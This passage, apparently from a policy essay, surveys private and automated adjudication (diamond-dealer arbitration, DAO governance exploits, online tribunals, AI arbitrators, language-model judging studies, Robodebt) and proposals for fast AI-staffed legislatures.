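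The club enforced its rulings much as the model predicts. It kept a ruling secret if the dealer paid promptly. If the dealer hadn't paid after ten working days, the club put up the dealer's picture in its rooms and told the world's other diamond exchanges, about twenty in all. A dealer who needed those exchanges to make a living would usually rather pay.

Dealers with an established reputation gained most from this system, since others gave them credit and they could settle quarrels quickly and quietly. Newcomers needed two years in the industry before they could apply, then faced a waiting list and two years on probation, though the rules were easier for members' children. Bernstein notes that the industry's secrecy kept out competitors and helped ward off government regulation. Because of that secrecy, a jeweller outside the club might never learn that a dealer had repeatedly lost cases.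 Members complained mainly that the arbitrators were unpredictable and tended to split the difference.

The club still relied on the state. New York courts refused to hear disputes that members had agreed to arbitrate, and would enforce an award if a dealer asked, though few needed to. The courts also supervised the arbitrators. After a letter in the club accused a member of sympathising with the Palestine Liberation Organization, a court sent his dispute to an independent arbitrator because the club might appear biased. After a 1951 antitrust suit over its refusal to deal with Germans, the club warned its members against restraining trade. Dealers could settle ordinary disputes outside the courts partly because the courts would step in when the club itself was the problem.

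### The DAO's waiting period

A blockchain is a ledger stored as identical copies on many computers. Some blockchains, such as Ethereum, can also store programs that hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that manages money through such a program, and its members usually vote in proportion to the tokens they own.

The first famous one was called The DAO. In the spring of 2016 it raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, to invest in projects that its members would choose. On 17 June someone used a flaw in its code to withdraw the same share of the money again and again, taking about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. No bank could freeze the account, and nobody could ask a judge to order the program to stop.

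But the program moved any money that members withdrew into a new fund, where it had to stay for about 27 days. The attacker would then have needed another proposal, with its own voting period, to get it out. The designers had included the delay to give other members time to join the new fund, and stopping thieves was a lucky side effect.

The humans used almost all of this time. Volunteers exploited the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether to safety. Developers wrote software to freeze the stolen money, then abandoned it in late June because it would have exposed the network to a different attack. On 20 July the operators of most of the network's computers adopted new software that moved the ether to a program where investors could claim refunds. That was 33 days after the theft, or 90 subjective years at k = 1,000. A year later, the US Securities and Exchange Commission published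 its conclusion that The DAO's tokens had been securities.

The rescue was faster than a typical court case but had few of a court's safeguards. In an informal poll, 87% of votes supported the change, but the voters held less than 6% of all ether. Several prominent Ethereum developers had served as The DAO's curators, so they were hardly neutral. People who had never invested in The DAO also had to choose between the two versions of the ledger, and a minority who thought the code's results should stand kept the old one running as Ethereum Classic. The decision did not set a precedent. In November 2017 a bug froze more than 500,000 ether in other people's wallets, and the following year a proposal to release it failed to win enough support. A court would have had to explain why it treated the two groups of victims differently.

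### Beanstalk's borrowed majority

Beanstalk, another organisation on Ethereum, ran a digital currency that was supposed to stay worth one dollar. People who deposited money could vote, and larger deposits gave them more votes. A two-thirds majority could pass an emergency proposal once it had been public for 24 hours.

On 16 April 2022 an attacker submitted proposals to hand over Beanstalk's funds, presenting one as a donation to Ukraine. The next day the attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrencies, deposited enough to hold more than two thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, emptied the treasury and repaid the loans. The attacker kept about $76 million, and Beanstalk lost an estimated $182 million in total.

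The attacker needed no collateral because these were flash loans, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. An Ethereum transaction takes effect either completely or not at all, so if the borrower can't repay, the loan never takes effect. This makes it safe to lend a billion dollars to an anonymous stranger. It also lets someone hold a two-thirds majority for only one transaction, which is a more extreme version of renting fast hardware on election day to get more speed-weighted votes.

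Even a mind at k = 1,000,000 couldn't have stepped in once the transaction had begun, because borrowing, voting and paying out happened as a single step. The 24 hours beforehand were long enough for a human to read the proposals, but nobody raised the alarm. Beanstalk had put its delay before the vote, when the proposals looked harmless because their author did not yet have a majority. It had no delay between the vote and the payout, when everyone would have known that the treasury was about to be emptied.

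### Delays that slow a vote down on purpose

Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, already had a safer design. Members had two days to study each proposal. The program then recorded how many votes each member had and opened voting for three days. A proposal that passed waited another two days before taking effect.

The program records how many votes each member has before voting starts, so someone who borrows tokens for a single transaction has no votes to cast. An attacker would have to buy tokens, or put up collateral to borrow them for longer. The last two days of the delay give members time to withdraw their money or organise resistance after they know the result. Many blockchain organisations now use similar rules.

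But the week-long procedure delays urgent fixes. In September 2021, an update to Compound contained a bug that paid some users far too much and put tokens worth about $80 million at risk. The developers found the problem within hours, but the program blocked any correction until the full procedure had run. While they waited, someone triggered a scheduled release that put more than $60 million in additional tokens at risk.

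Delay also does little to stop a patient buyer from winning a vote. In July 2024 a group of large token holders narrowly passed a proposal to move about $24 million of Compound's tokens into a product they controlled. They had bought or gathered their votes openly, so recording the votes early made no difference. But the two-day wait gave the other members time to bargain, and the group agreed to cancel the transfer in return for a plan to share some of Compound's income with token holders.

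Some organisations let a small committee pause the program or veto a proposal in an emergency. This is another form of delegation, so the committee also needs to be watched. Power in ordinary votes is often concentrated too. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, looked at ten large DAOs in 2022 and found that less than 1% of token holders had 90% of the votes.

### Token-holder courts

Blockchain programs cannot verify whether a builder finished a wall or a politician signed a treaty, so some refer such questions to courts of token holders. Kleros, which launched in 2018, draws jurors at random from people who have deposited its tokens, and those with larger deposits are more likely to be chosen. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a fee, and those in the minority lose part of their deposit. This encourages jurors to study the evidence if they expect the others to do so, but a juror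 who is sure the others will get it wrong earns more by voting with them.

Suppose a litigant secretly controls 30% of the deposits. The chance of controlling at least two of three jurors is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 22%.

Losers can appeal to larger juries of 7, then 15, then 31. With 31 jurors, the same litigant's chance of a majority falls to about 1%. Appeals therefore protect against someone with a minority of the deposits but would help someone with more than half.

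UMA's token holders decide disputed bets on Polymarket, a prediction market. Someone proposes a result, others have two hours to object, and repeated objections lead to a vote that takes about two days. In March 2025 the voters ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with President Trump, although Ukraine and the United States did not sign one until 30 April. Trading on the question had totaled about $7 million. One holder reportedly cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket said the ruling contradicted its guidance but refused to pay refunds.

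The holder's motive is unclear, but the system lets voters bet on the questions they decide. Buying votes can therefore be profitable whenever the bets are worth more than the buyer would lose on the tokens. This is like letting a litigant buy the judge in the model with the record-keeping judge.

UMA responded in August 2025 by allowing only 37 listed accounts, mostly people with good records, to propose results for Polymarket. An open system had adopted something like the diamond dealers' entry rules. The change should reduce careless proposals, but the token holders still decide disputes. The wording of a bet can matter as much as who votes on it. In January 2026, with more than $10 million at stake, Polymarket held that the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, did not count as an invasion, which angered users who had bet on one.

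### AI agents as traders

Companies have started to build payment systems for AI agents, but these mostly record what an agent has promised and leave others to judge disputes. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, creates a signed record of what the user authorised. If an agent buys the wrong flight, the record helps a card company decide whether the user, the agent's developer or the shop should pay. Coinbase's x402, from May 2025, lets an agent pay for data or computing within seconds in a digital currency. It has no equivalent of a card refund, so an agent that receives useless data must rely on the seller's goodwill. Use of x402 jumped in October 2025, but much of the increase came from people buying a speculative token, so transaction counts are poor evidence that agents do business this way.

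ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard proposed in August 2025, comes closest to the medieval judge's records. It gives agents a public identity and lets their customers leave feedback. But an agent with a bad record can open a new account, and an agent's owner can create fake customers to praise it. A judge's records are useful only if merchants cannot change their names. The run-time checks in Blycha and colleagues' AULA design avoid this problem by tying each agent to a legal person, which makes the system depend on the state again. Agents could instead put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat, but honest newcomers without money would then find it hard to start.

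The judge's records also have no effect unless traders consult them. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers had AI agents buy from one another in a simulated market. The buyers strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a quick reply could be worth ten to thirty times as much as better quality. Sellers in such a market would gain more from speed than from a good reputation. Newer models may choose more carefully, but this would need testing before anyone relied on reputation to keep agents honest.

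### Where private judgments need the state

A private court can take away money that a program already holds or exclude someone from a network, but it can't evict a tenant. In one Mexican case, a landlord and tenant had agreed that an arbitrator would submit their dispute to Kleros. The jurors decided for the landlord, the arbitrator copied their decision into a formal award, and a Mexican court enforced it in 2021. The jurors were quick, but the landlord still had to wait for the court. Digital minds would also have to wait for a court to enforce any judgment they won over a building, a power supply or a human's bank account.

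Reputation also fails to deter anyone who can gain more from one theft than from a lifetime of honest trade. The anonymous Beanstalk attacker made $76 million in a single transaction. A copy that expects to end within the hour has even less to lose. Against such thieves, a community needs safeguards that prevent theft, such as the waiting periods, or the power to find and punish people who never intend to come back.

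Members of a network cannot consent on behalf of outsiders. If a club of fast traders agreed to buy up a city's electricity, its arbitrators might resolve every quarrel among the traders fairly and still leave the residents without power. The residents would need a court they could petition without the club's permission, and enough notice to do so.

Blockchain votes can conflict with state law, as one did at Mango Markets, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. In October 2022 a trader, Avraham Eisenberg, drove up the price of Mango's token and borrowed about $110 million against his inflated holdings. Within days, Mango's token holders voted to let him keep about $47 million if he returned the rest, and promised not to pursue criminal charges. The vote did not bind American prosecutors, who had him arrested that December. A jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in April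 2024, but a judge set the verdict aside in May 2025, partly because Mango had no terms of service or rules against what he did, so prosecutors had not proved that he had deceived anyone. Communities that leave all their rules to code may therefore find that a court has nothing to enforce when they need its help.

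## Online dispute resolution and AI judges

Courts and companies have also tried to speed up adjudication by moving disputes online. Online dispute resolution means settling disputes through software, with or without a human decision-maker. In most current systems, software collects the claim and steers the parties towards a settlement, and a person decides whatever they can't settle. The wait depends mainly on how many cases reach that person.

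| System | Caseload | Time per case | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay and PayPal | about 60 million disputes a year, around 2010 | days to weeks | no published figure |
| British Columbia's online tribunal | 8,806 new claims in 2024/25 | 277 days on average | about 2% of final decisions |
| China's three internet courts | 118,764 cases by October 2019 | 38 days on average | about 2% of rulings |
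| AI Arbitrator for construction disputes | no award by March 2026 | 30–45 days claimed | no awards to appeal |

### Refunds on eBay

The figure of 60 million disputes comes from Colin Rule, who ran online dispute resolution at eBay and PayPal from 2003 to 2011. He also said that software settled about 90% of them without staff. Both numbers come from an insider and are unaudited. Many of the disputes were about parcels too cheap to sue over.

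A buyer whose lamp arrives broken opens a request on eBay and picks a reason from a short list. The seller has three business days to offer a refund or another solution. If that fails, the buyer can ask eBay to step in, and eBay usually decides within about two days. The loser then has 30 days to appeal. eBay can work this fast because nearly every complaint fits one of a few categories and it can take the money back from the seller without going to court.

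In a 2012 article on the economics of redress, Rule compared buyers' activity before and after a dispute. Most bought more afterwards, even if they had lost. The exceptions were buyers whose disputes had lasted more than six weeks. Rule concluded that people would rather lose quickly than wait. But the slow disputes may have been the nastiest ones, so delay may not be the only reason those buyers did not buy more.

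### An online tribunal with a queue

The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which opened in 2016, decides small claims of up to C$5,000, condominium disputes and a few other kinds of case. An ordinary claim might involve a roofer who wants C$3,000 from a homeowner who thinks the work was bad. The tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* describes the stages of such a claim.

1. The roofer answers questions in a free online tool, which gives legal information and template letters. If these don't help, he files a claim. Only a quarter of the 35,146 sessions that year led to one.
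2. The two sides try to negotiate on a private online platform.
3. If they fail, a human case manager helps them look for an agreement, which can become an enforceable order.
4. If they still disagree, they upload their evidence and a human tribunal member decides, usually without a spoken hearing. The courts will enforce the decision.

If the homeowner never responds, a tribunal member can decide without her and will generally assume she is liable. The tribunal made about a thousand of these default decisions in the year. More than half of all disputes ended in agreement or withdrawal, and 23% needed a final decision.

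The Civil Resolution Tribunal has become slower despite its software. The average dispute took 150 days in 2022/23 and 277 two years later. New claims had grown by 66% since 2021/22, and the tribunal blames the delay on a lack of money to hire enough staff and members. Its monthly statistics from mid-2026 add up to 9,874 open disputes, with 906 opened and 848 closed that month. At that rate, it would need almost a year to clear the backlog even if nobody filed another claim.

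The tribunal can still move quickly on cases it prioritizes. It gives priority to people who want an intimate image taken down, and those cases took 58 days on average. But unless the tribunal adds staff, prioritizing some claimants makes the rest wait longer.

Parties filed 33 applications for judicial review in 2024/25, about one for every 48 final decisions. This could mean that people accept the decisions, or that a dispute over C$3,000 isn't worth taking to the province's Supreme Court. Those who do seek review may wait a long time. In August 2022 the tribunal decided that an inflatable hot tub on a roof terrace counted as "patio furniture" under a building's bylaws, and the Court of Appeal overturned that decision about two years later.

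Judges have also had to decide when the tribunal is moving too fast. In one condominium case, a court set aside the tribunal's decision because it had not properly considered whether it needed an oral hearing to find out who was telling the truth. In another, a contractor complained that his expert had not been allowed into the client's home. The court refused to make the tribunal order inspections on its own initiative, because the legislature had told the tribunal to be speedy and informal.

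### China's internet courts

China opened an internet court in Hangzhou in 2017, then others in Beijing and Guangzhou in 2018. They hear disputes over matters such as online shopping, copyright and online loans. Parties file documents and attend hearings through a website or app. In a December 2019 white paper, China's Supreme People's Court reported that the average hearing lasted 45 minutes and the average case 38 days, about half as long as in a conventional court. These figures come from a government promoting its courts, and the cases suit online handling because a shopping platform already holds most of the evidence.

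The Hangzhou court also allows hearings in which the parties and the judge don't have to be present at the same time. Each logs in when convenient, reads what the others have written and replies within a set period. This could work well for minds that run at different speeds. A mind at k = 1,000 could answer a question within seconds and slow down until the human replied, instead of sitting through a 45-minute hearing that felt like a month.

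Humans still give the judgments. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court instructed China's courts that AI may assist judges but must not decide in their place, however far the technology advances.

### The AI Arbitrator

Arbitrators are private judges whom the parties agree to obey. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. The association trained the system on more than 1,500 earlier awards, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026). The association's *AI Arbitrator* page sets out the procedure.

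1. Both parties agree to use the system and submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The AI summarises each side's claims and exhibits, and the parties correct its mistakes.
3. It produces a summary of the whole case with a timeline and a list of issues, and the parties comment on this too.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the summary and comments, and edits the issues. The AI then analyses them, and the arbitrator can send back corrections.
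5. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it as needed, signs it and takes responsibility for it.

The association claims on its website that this saves 20–25% of the time and at least 35% of the cost. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports a different claim by the association, that cases take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would save 40–50% of the time. Neither claim can rest on much experience, because the system had not produced its first award as of March 2026, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

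Quinn Emanuel gives the need for both sides' consent as one reason. A builder waiting for payment would like a ruling in a month, but the client who owes the money may be happy to wait for a slower one and can refuse consent.

The human arbitrator sees a complete draft before deciding, which makes it tempting to accept the draft. The parties never see the draft or the analysis behind it, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator changed anything. The association could test how carefully its arbitrators review drafts by putting errors in some practice drafts and counting how many they catch.

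A recent Canadian case is a reason to run such a test. In August 2025 an arbitrator in Montreal ruled for a health authority in a dispute over care services. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that an AI tool had invented every legal authority he cited. The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award on 22 April 2026 and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator (Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026)). More than eight months after the award, the parties had to start again. The court held that arbitrators may not let AI decide for them, but it did not forbid them to use it.

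The same award might have survived in the United States. A federal court can overturn an arbitration award only on narrow grounds, such as bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, and generally cannot examine the reasoning. David Horton, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, doubts that an invented citation would be enough to overturn an award. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a customer accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case. A court dismissed the challenge in December 2025 because it had no jurisdiction, and did not rule on whether an arbitrator may use ChatGPT that way.

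From 1 January 2027, a California statute will bar arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI (Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026)). The American Arbitration Association opposed the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. An early draft would have kept the AI Arbitrator out of California altogether, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026). It is unclear whether the final text does so. WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) notes that the law leaves open where assistance ends and delegation begins. An arbitrator who accepts an AI's list of issues has arguably delegated part of the decision, because an argument missing from the list is unlikely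 to win.

### Language models against federal judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested how AI would decide a case by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The defendant was appealing against a conviction for war crimes. The experimenters independently varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent, which produced four versions of the materials.

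The human judges were influenced by sympathy. GPT-4o, like law students who had taken part in the same experiment, was strongly influenced by precedent but not by sympathy. Posner and Saran tried different prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked.

*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of the research, concludes that AI should support human judges and not replace them, because human judgment has a value of its own. One could draw the opposite conclusion from the same result, because a convicted man whose appeal fails because he seemed unpleasant has good reason to prefer GPT-4o as his judge.

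Their second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested the newer GPT-5 with an experiment previously run on 61 federal judges. Participants had to decide which state's law should govern a claim arising from a car accident. Some versions of the case called for a rule that leads mechanically to one state's law, and others called for a standard that requires weighing each state's connection to the case. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges. The judges did somewhat better with the rule than with the standard, but the difference could have been due to chance. Some of the older models in the study did much worse than GPT-5.

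A perfect score on one type of problem is impressive but narrow. The experimenters decided what counted as correct, which is easy to defend for a rule but harder for a standard meant to leave room for judgment. The human judges also did only a short exercise, without clerks, opposing lawyers or a real person whose money was at stake.

In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi asked models to interpret legal texts whose meaning was open to dispute. Their answers depended heavily on how he phrased the prompt, which model he used and how he converted its output into an answer. They also differed from how ordinary people in a survey interpreted the words. Choi attributes this partly to post-training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from a mass of text. In a separate 2025 study, Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van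 Durme gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 500 hard questions from real cases. When they repeated exactly the same question, the models sometimes named a different winner.

These results are compatible because a model may be very reliable when the law gives one answer and unstable when it does not. Parties tend to settle the cases they can predict, so the cases that reach a judge are more often those without a single answer. Newer models than Choi's may well be more consistent, but an ambiguous text has no correct answer to check against, so this kind of test can establish little beyond consistency.

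A litigant could take advantage of a judge that is sensitive to wording. The American Arbitration Association also offers a "Resolution Simulator", which uses the same AI as the AI Arbitrator to model how an arbitrator might see a case before anyone files it. It needs only one party's documents. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026), a law firm's guide, suggests using it for a trial run and writing submissions with AI readability in mind. A human lawyer might try three drafts, but a mind at k = 1,000 could try thousands in an afternoon and file the one that won most often. The human arbitrator would see only a well-written argument.

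### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can go wrong when a government automates decisions and leaves the people affected to find the mistakes. From 2015 to 2019, it used ordinary data matching and arithmetic to search for welfare overpayments, comparing recipients' own reports with their tax records.

Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office had figures for longer periods, usually a year. If the recipient didn't supply payslips, the system divided the annual income by 26 and used the result as the person's income for every fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and drew a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the second half. The system would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income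 above A$100 (simplified rates), she would appear entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. The system would then bill her for 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, although she owed nothing.

Officials had previously checked about 20,000 such discrepancies a year by hand, often by contacting employers. At its height, Robodebt sent out about 20,000 letters a week. Recipients had to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in June 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of A$751 million.

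The existing checks identified the error but did not stop it. Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging would probably be unlawful. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and each decision settled only the case at hand. The government neither appealed nor changed the system, so people who appealed could win while the same error kept producing new debts.

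Legal Aid lawyers then tried to get a ruling that would cover everyone. The government recalculated their first client's debt to zero before a court could decide her case. In November 2019, it conceded in the second case that the debt had no legal basis, and it stopped relying on averages. A royal commission reported in July 2023, eight years after the scheme began, and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025, the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

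### Ten thousand hearings a day

The usual safeguard for automated decisions is an appeal to a human. If a system issued a million rulings a day and the losers appealed against 1% of them, humans would have to hear 10,000 appeals a day. British Columbia's tribunal had 18 members at the end of the 2024/25 financial year and made about 2,700 final and default decisions that year, or 150 per member. At that pace, hearing 10,000 appeals a day would require more than 24,000 members. If nobody heard the appeals, the queue would reach 860,000 cases in 86 days, equal to the entire backlog of Britain's tribunals at the end of March 2026 (*Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*, 2026).

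The 1% may be too low. About 2% of decisions led to an appeal or judicial review in British Columbia and in China's internet courts, where humans had to spend time and money to challenge them. Kolt expects AI agents to become "consumers of law" that might sue a supplier for data it never delivered. An agent that could appeal without spending time or money might as well appeal every time it lost.

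One answer is to automate the appeals too. Say 2,000 of the 10,000 appeals are against wrong rulings, and a second system reviews all 10,000 with a 1% error rate. It would reverse 1,980 of the wrong rulings and 80 of the correct ones. If humans heard only the cases where the two systems disagreed, they would have 2,060 hearings a day, and only 20 people would wrongly lose twice.

This assumes that the second system's mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If it repeated half of them, more than a thousand people a day would wrongly lose twice, and no human would look at their cases. A state could reduce the overlap by using models from different developers. But Choi's results suggest that different models would often disagree about ambiguous texts, which would send more cases back to the humans.

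Humans could also decide a random sample of cases again, whether or not anyone has appealed. If 1% of a million rulings are wrong, a daily sample of 1,000 would contain about ten errors. The state could suspend the system whenever the sample contained more than 20, which would happen by chance less than once a year. A check like this would probably have stopped Robodebt within days, because the error was in the method and affected a large share of the debts. It would have protected people who were too ill, busy or frightened to appeal.

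Sampling does little for the other 9,990 or so people who get a wrong ruling that day. It can also miss errors that affect a small group. If only 100 of the million rulings concern foster carers, for example, the sample will include one about every ten days, so the reviewers would have to sample such groups separately.

Test cases suit errors of law, but not disputes of fact such as whether a particular roofer did a bad job. If thousands of appeals raise the same legal question, a court can hear one of them properly and apply the answer to the rest. One judgment on whether averaging was lawful could have settled the question for all 433,000 people. The decision must be public and bind the agency, and the agency must not be able to avoid a ruling by cancelling the claimant's debt. The state should also stop collecting from people in the same position until the court has decided.

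Hanson's "gambled" lawsuits, with odds of one in a hundred, would cut the 10,000 hearings to 100. A company with many claims might accept that, but someone who needs A$5,850 for rent can't rely on a 1% chance of A$585,000.

Some disputes would still need human hearings under any combination of these methods, because they depend on facts specific to one person. A state could hold more of these hearings if it sampled decisions for systematic errors and used test cases to settle shared questions, because far fewer people would then need to appeal individually.

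### A right to a human judge

EU law comes closest to a right to a human judge. The AI Act treats AI as high-risk if courts use it to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case, or if it is used in similar ways in arbitration and mediation. The duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027. Software that only anonymises or translates documents is exempt. The Act's preamble says final decisions must remain "a human-driven activity", but a preamble is not binding by itself. EU data protection law also gives people a right not to face purely automated decisions with legal effects, subject to exceptions. One exception lets a state authorise such decisions if it provides safeguards.

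One reason to want a human judge is that a human may notice when a rule makes no sense in an unusual case. Human judges can also be disciplined or removed for behaving badly, and many people simply expect another person to hear them. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked Americans to rate the fairness of legal proceedings before human and AI judges. Participants rated the human judges' proceedings as fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI gave litigants a hearing and reasons they could understand. So part of the preference for human judges is a preference for good procedure, which a tribunal with an AI judge could also provide.

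Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that people would be better off with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Robodebt partly supports him, since a human clerk told to divide annual income by 26 would have produced the same false debts, only more slowly. But humans had to recognise that the method was unlawful, and someone would also need the power to enforce the right Huq proposes.

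Defenders of AI judges can also argue that years of delay deny justice. Someone who waits 277 days for C$3,000 may have borrowed at high interest by then, and a right to a human judge does little good if no judge is available. This argument is strong where the alternative is no decision at all, but weaker where the government causes the delay. British Columbia's tribunal spent C$2,109 per dispute in 2024/25 and says it could resolve cases sooner with more staff. A government could underfund its human judges until nobody wanted to wait for them, then cite the number of people choosing AI judges as proof that the public preferred them.

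A reasonable compromise would be a quick automated ruling that the loser could appeal to a human judge. The ruling could take effect at once if a court could easily undo it later, as with a refund between two solvent companies. Evictions and deportations are harder to undo, so they would have to wait for any appeal. Some losers would then appeal only to gain time, so the court might require appellants to deposit the disputed money unless they cannot afford it.

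For digital minds, the judge's speed might matter more than whether the judge is human. At k = 1,000, British Columbia's average of 277 days would last more than 750 subjective years. Two litigants at that speed might both prefer a judge who thinks as fast as they do, and they could agree to one through arbitration. If one party were human, a fast judge could still rule within the hour, but the appeal deadline would have to be set in calendar time.

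## Legislative bodies staffed by AI or emulated officials

A judge running at k = 1,000 could rule within the hour but still have to apply a statute that humans last amended 5,000 of the judge's subjective years ago. One response is to staff the legislature with AI or emulated officials, who would write rules for fast minds at roughly the speed those minds run. They would act on behalf of a slower public, which would set their goals and review their work afterwards. Congress has a similar arrangement with the Federal Reserve, but these officials would write general laws instead of setting one interest rate.

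### Six steps

Suppose 10,000 ems at k = 1,000 live in a human state. Some of them borrow money against their future running time, and lenders begin to switch off those who default. If a human parliament took six months to ban this, the ems would experience the wait as 500 years. A fast legislature could deal with it as follows.

1. The human electorate, through its parliament, gives the legislature a mandate. The officials may regulate contracts between ems, for example, but may not touch the electricity supply or the right to vote.
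2. The state appoints the officials and chooses their speed, k.
3. The officials debate the loans for 30 subjective days and forbid lenders to switch anyone off. At k = 1,000 this takes 43 minutes. The rule takes effect at once, but only provisionally.
4. Every week, human auditors pick some of the new rules at random and compare them with the mandate. They can suspend a rule that breaks it.
5. Once a year, the human parliament votes on the rules in force.
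6. Any rule that parliament does not approve lapses after a short notice period.

Published proposals cover parts of this design. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher (2025) worries about an American president commanding a government run by AI. He proposes giving Congress AI as strong as the president's and as much computing power. Congress's AI would inspect everything the executive's AI did and pass anything suspicious to a small committee of human senators. If the senators found abuse, Congress could stop paying for the executive's computing. Fisher thinks Congress must be able to do this quickly because a month's delay might allow the equivalent of years of subversion. This is a more ambitious version of the audits in step 4, but humans would still make the laws.

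*Democracy on Mars 3*, an essay about designing a democracy from scratch, comes closer to step 3. Citizens would tell personal AI systems what they want, and the systems would deliberate with one another and write policy from those conversations. Humans might still sign bills and veto bad ones. The essay calls for government that responds to its citizens in near-real time, but it assumes those citizens are human, so it doesn't consider officials who would experience centuries between vetoes.

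The chosen speed, the provisional rules and the automatic repeal are a reconstruction that draws on sunset clauses and on Ackerman's scheme for emergencies, in which powers end unless legislators vote to continue them.

### Drafting and voting by language model

Nobody has built a fast legislature, but researchers have tested two skills AI officials would need: drafting text that people with different views can accept, and predicting how a person would vote.

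In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the first skill with the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* explains how the system handles a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion.
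2. A language model writes a number of candidate statements for the whole group, perhaps 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates. The system treats these predictions as ballots in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the leading statements.
4. The members rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the members vote again.

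*Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, describes experiments with 5,734 participants in which people preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases. The AI produced a statement in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes, and one question took about 15 minutes in all. The groups also disagreed less afterwards, and the results held in a virtual assembly that matched the British population. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that its simulated election contributed most.

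Minds at k = 1,000 would finish those 15 minutes of work in under a second of ordinary time, so a fast legislature could repeat the procedure for every clause of a bill. But 56% is a modest advantage, and the participants were approving statements, not laws they would have to obey. The researchers also chose the questions, which is a large part of a legislature's power. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave the minority more than its proportional share. The extra weight might protect minorities or reward whoever complains most.

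The machine has to predict people's preferences, and its predictions can be badly wrong. In *Generative AI Voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) gave three language models facts about real voters and asked them to vote as those people would. The researchers simulated more than 50,000 voters across 306 elections, based on US national elections and a vote in the Swiss town of Aarau on how to spend a public budget. In the two-choice American elections, the models' votes were 82.3% consistent with the real ones. In Aarau, where residents chose among many projects, consistency for individual voters fell to 5.2%.

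The Aarau result is more relevant because a legislature rarely faces only two options. Some of the errors cancelled out when Majumdar and colleagues added up the votes. Consistency in which projects won averaged 68.8% under counting rules designed to give each group of voters its proportional share. AI stand-ins also worked better for people likely to abstain, such as those with little interest in politics, than for voters chosen at random. The study used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model, all long out of date. Current models may do much better, but finding out would require repeating the test.

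*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir et al., 2025) suggests trying AI representatives in company votes first. Few small investors want to study hundreds of shareholder proposals a year. When the fund manager Vanguard let some of its investors choose a voting policy, only 2% of those eligible took part. Under the paper's plan, each investor would describe their views to an AI representative, which would estimate the probability that they would support a given resolution. The fund would then add up the estimates, weighted by each investor's share of the fund.

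Suppose three investors own 60%, 30% and 10% of a fund, and their estimated support for a proposal is 45%, 90% and 90%. Weighted by ownership, total support is 63%. But if the fund first rounds each estimate to a yes or a no, only 40% of the votes are in favour. Fulay and colleagues allow either method, so a technical choice that few investors would notice could decide the vote.

They propose checking the estimates against investors' real votes, which would be a good test. They also hope that AI could eventually predict how someone would vote with more time and knowledge, but no real vote could confirm such a prediction. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no trial. Preferences would also go out of date much sooner in a fast legislature. If officials at k = 1,000 passed one law per subjective week, a representative would vote about 143 times per calendar day, mostly on questions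 its human had never heard of.

### The Emirates and Albania

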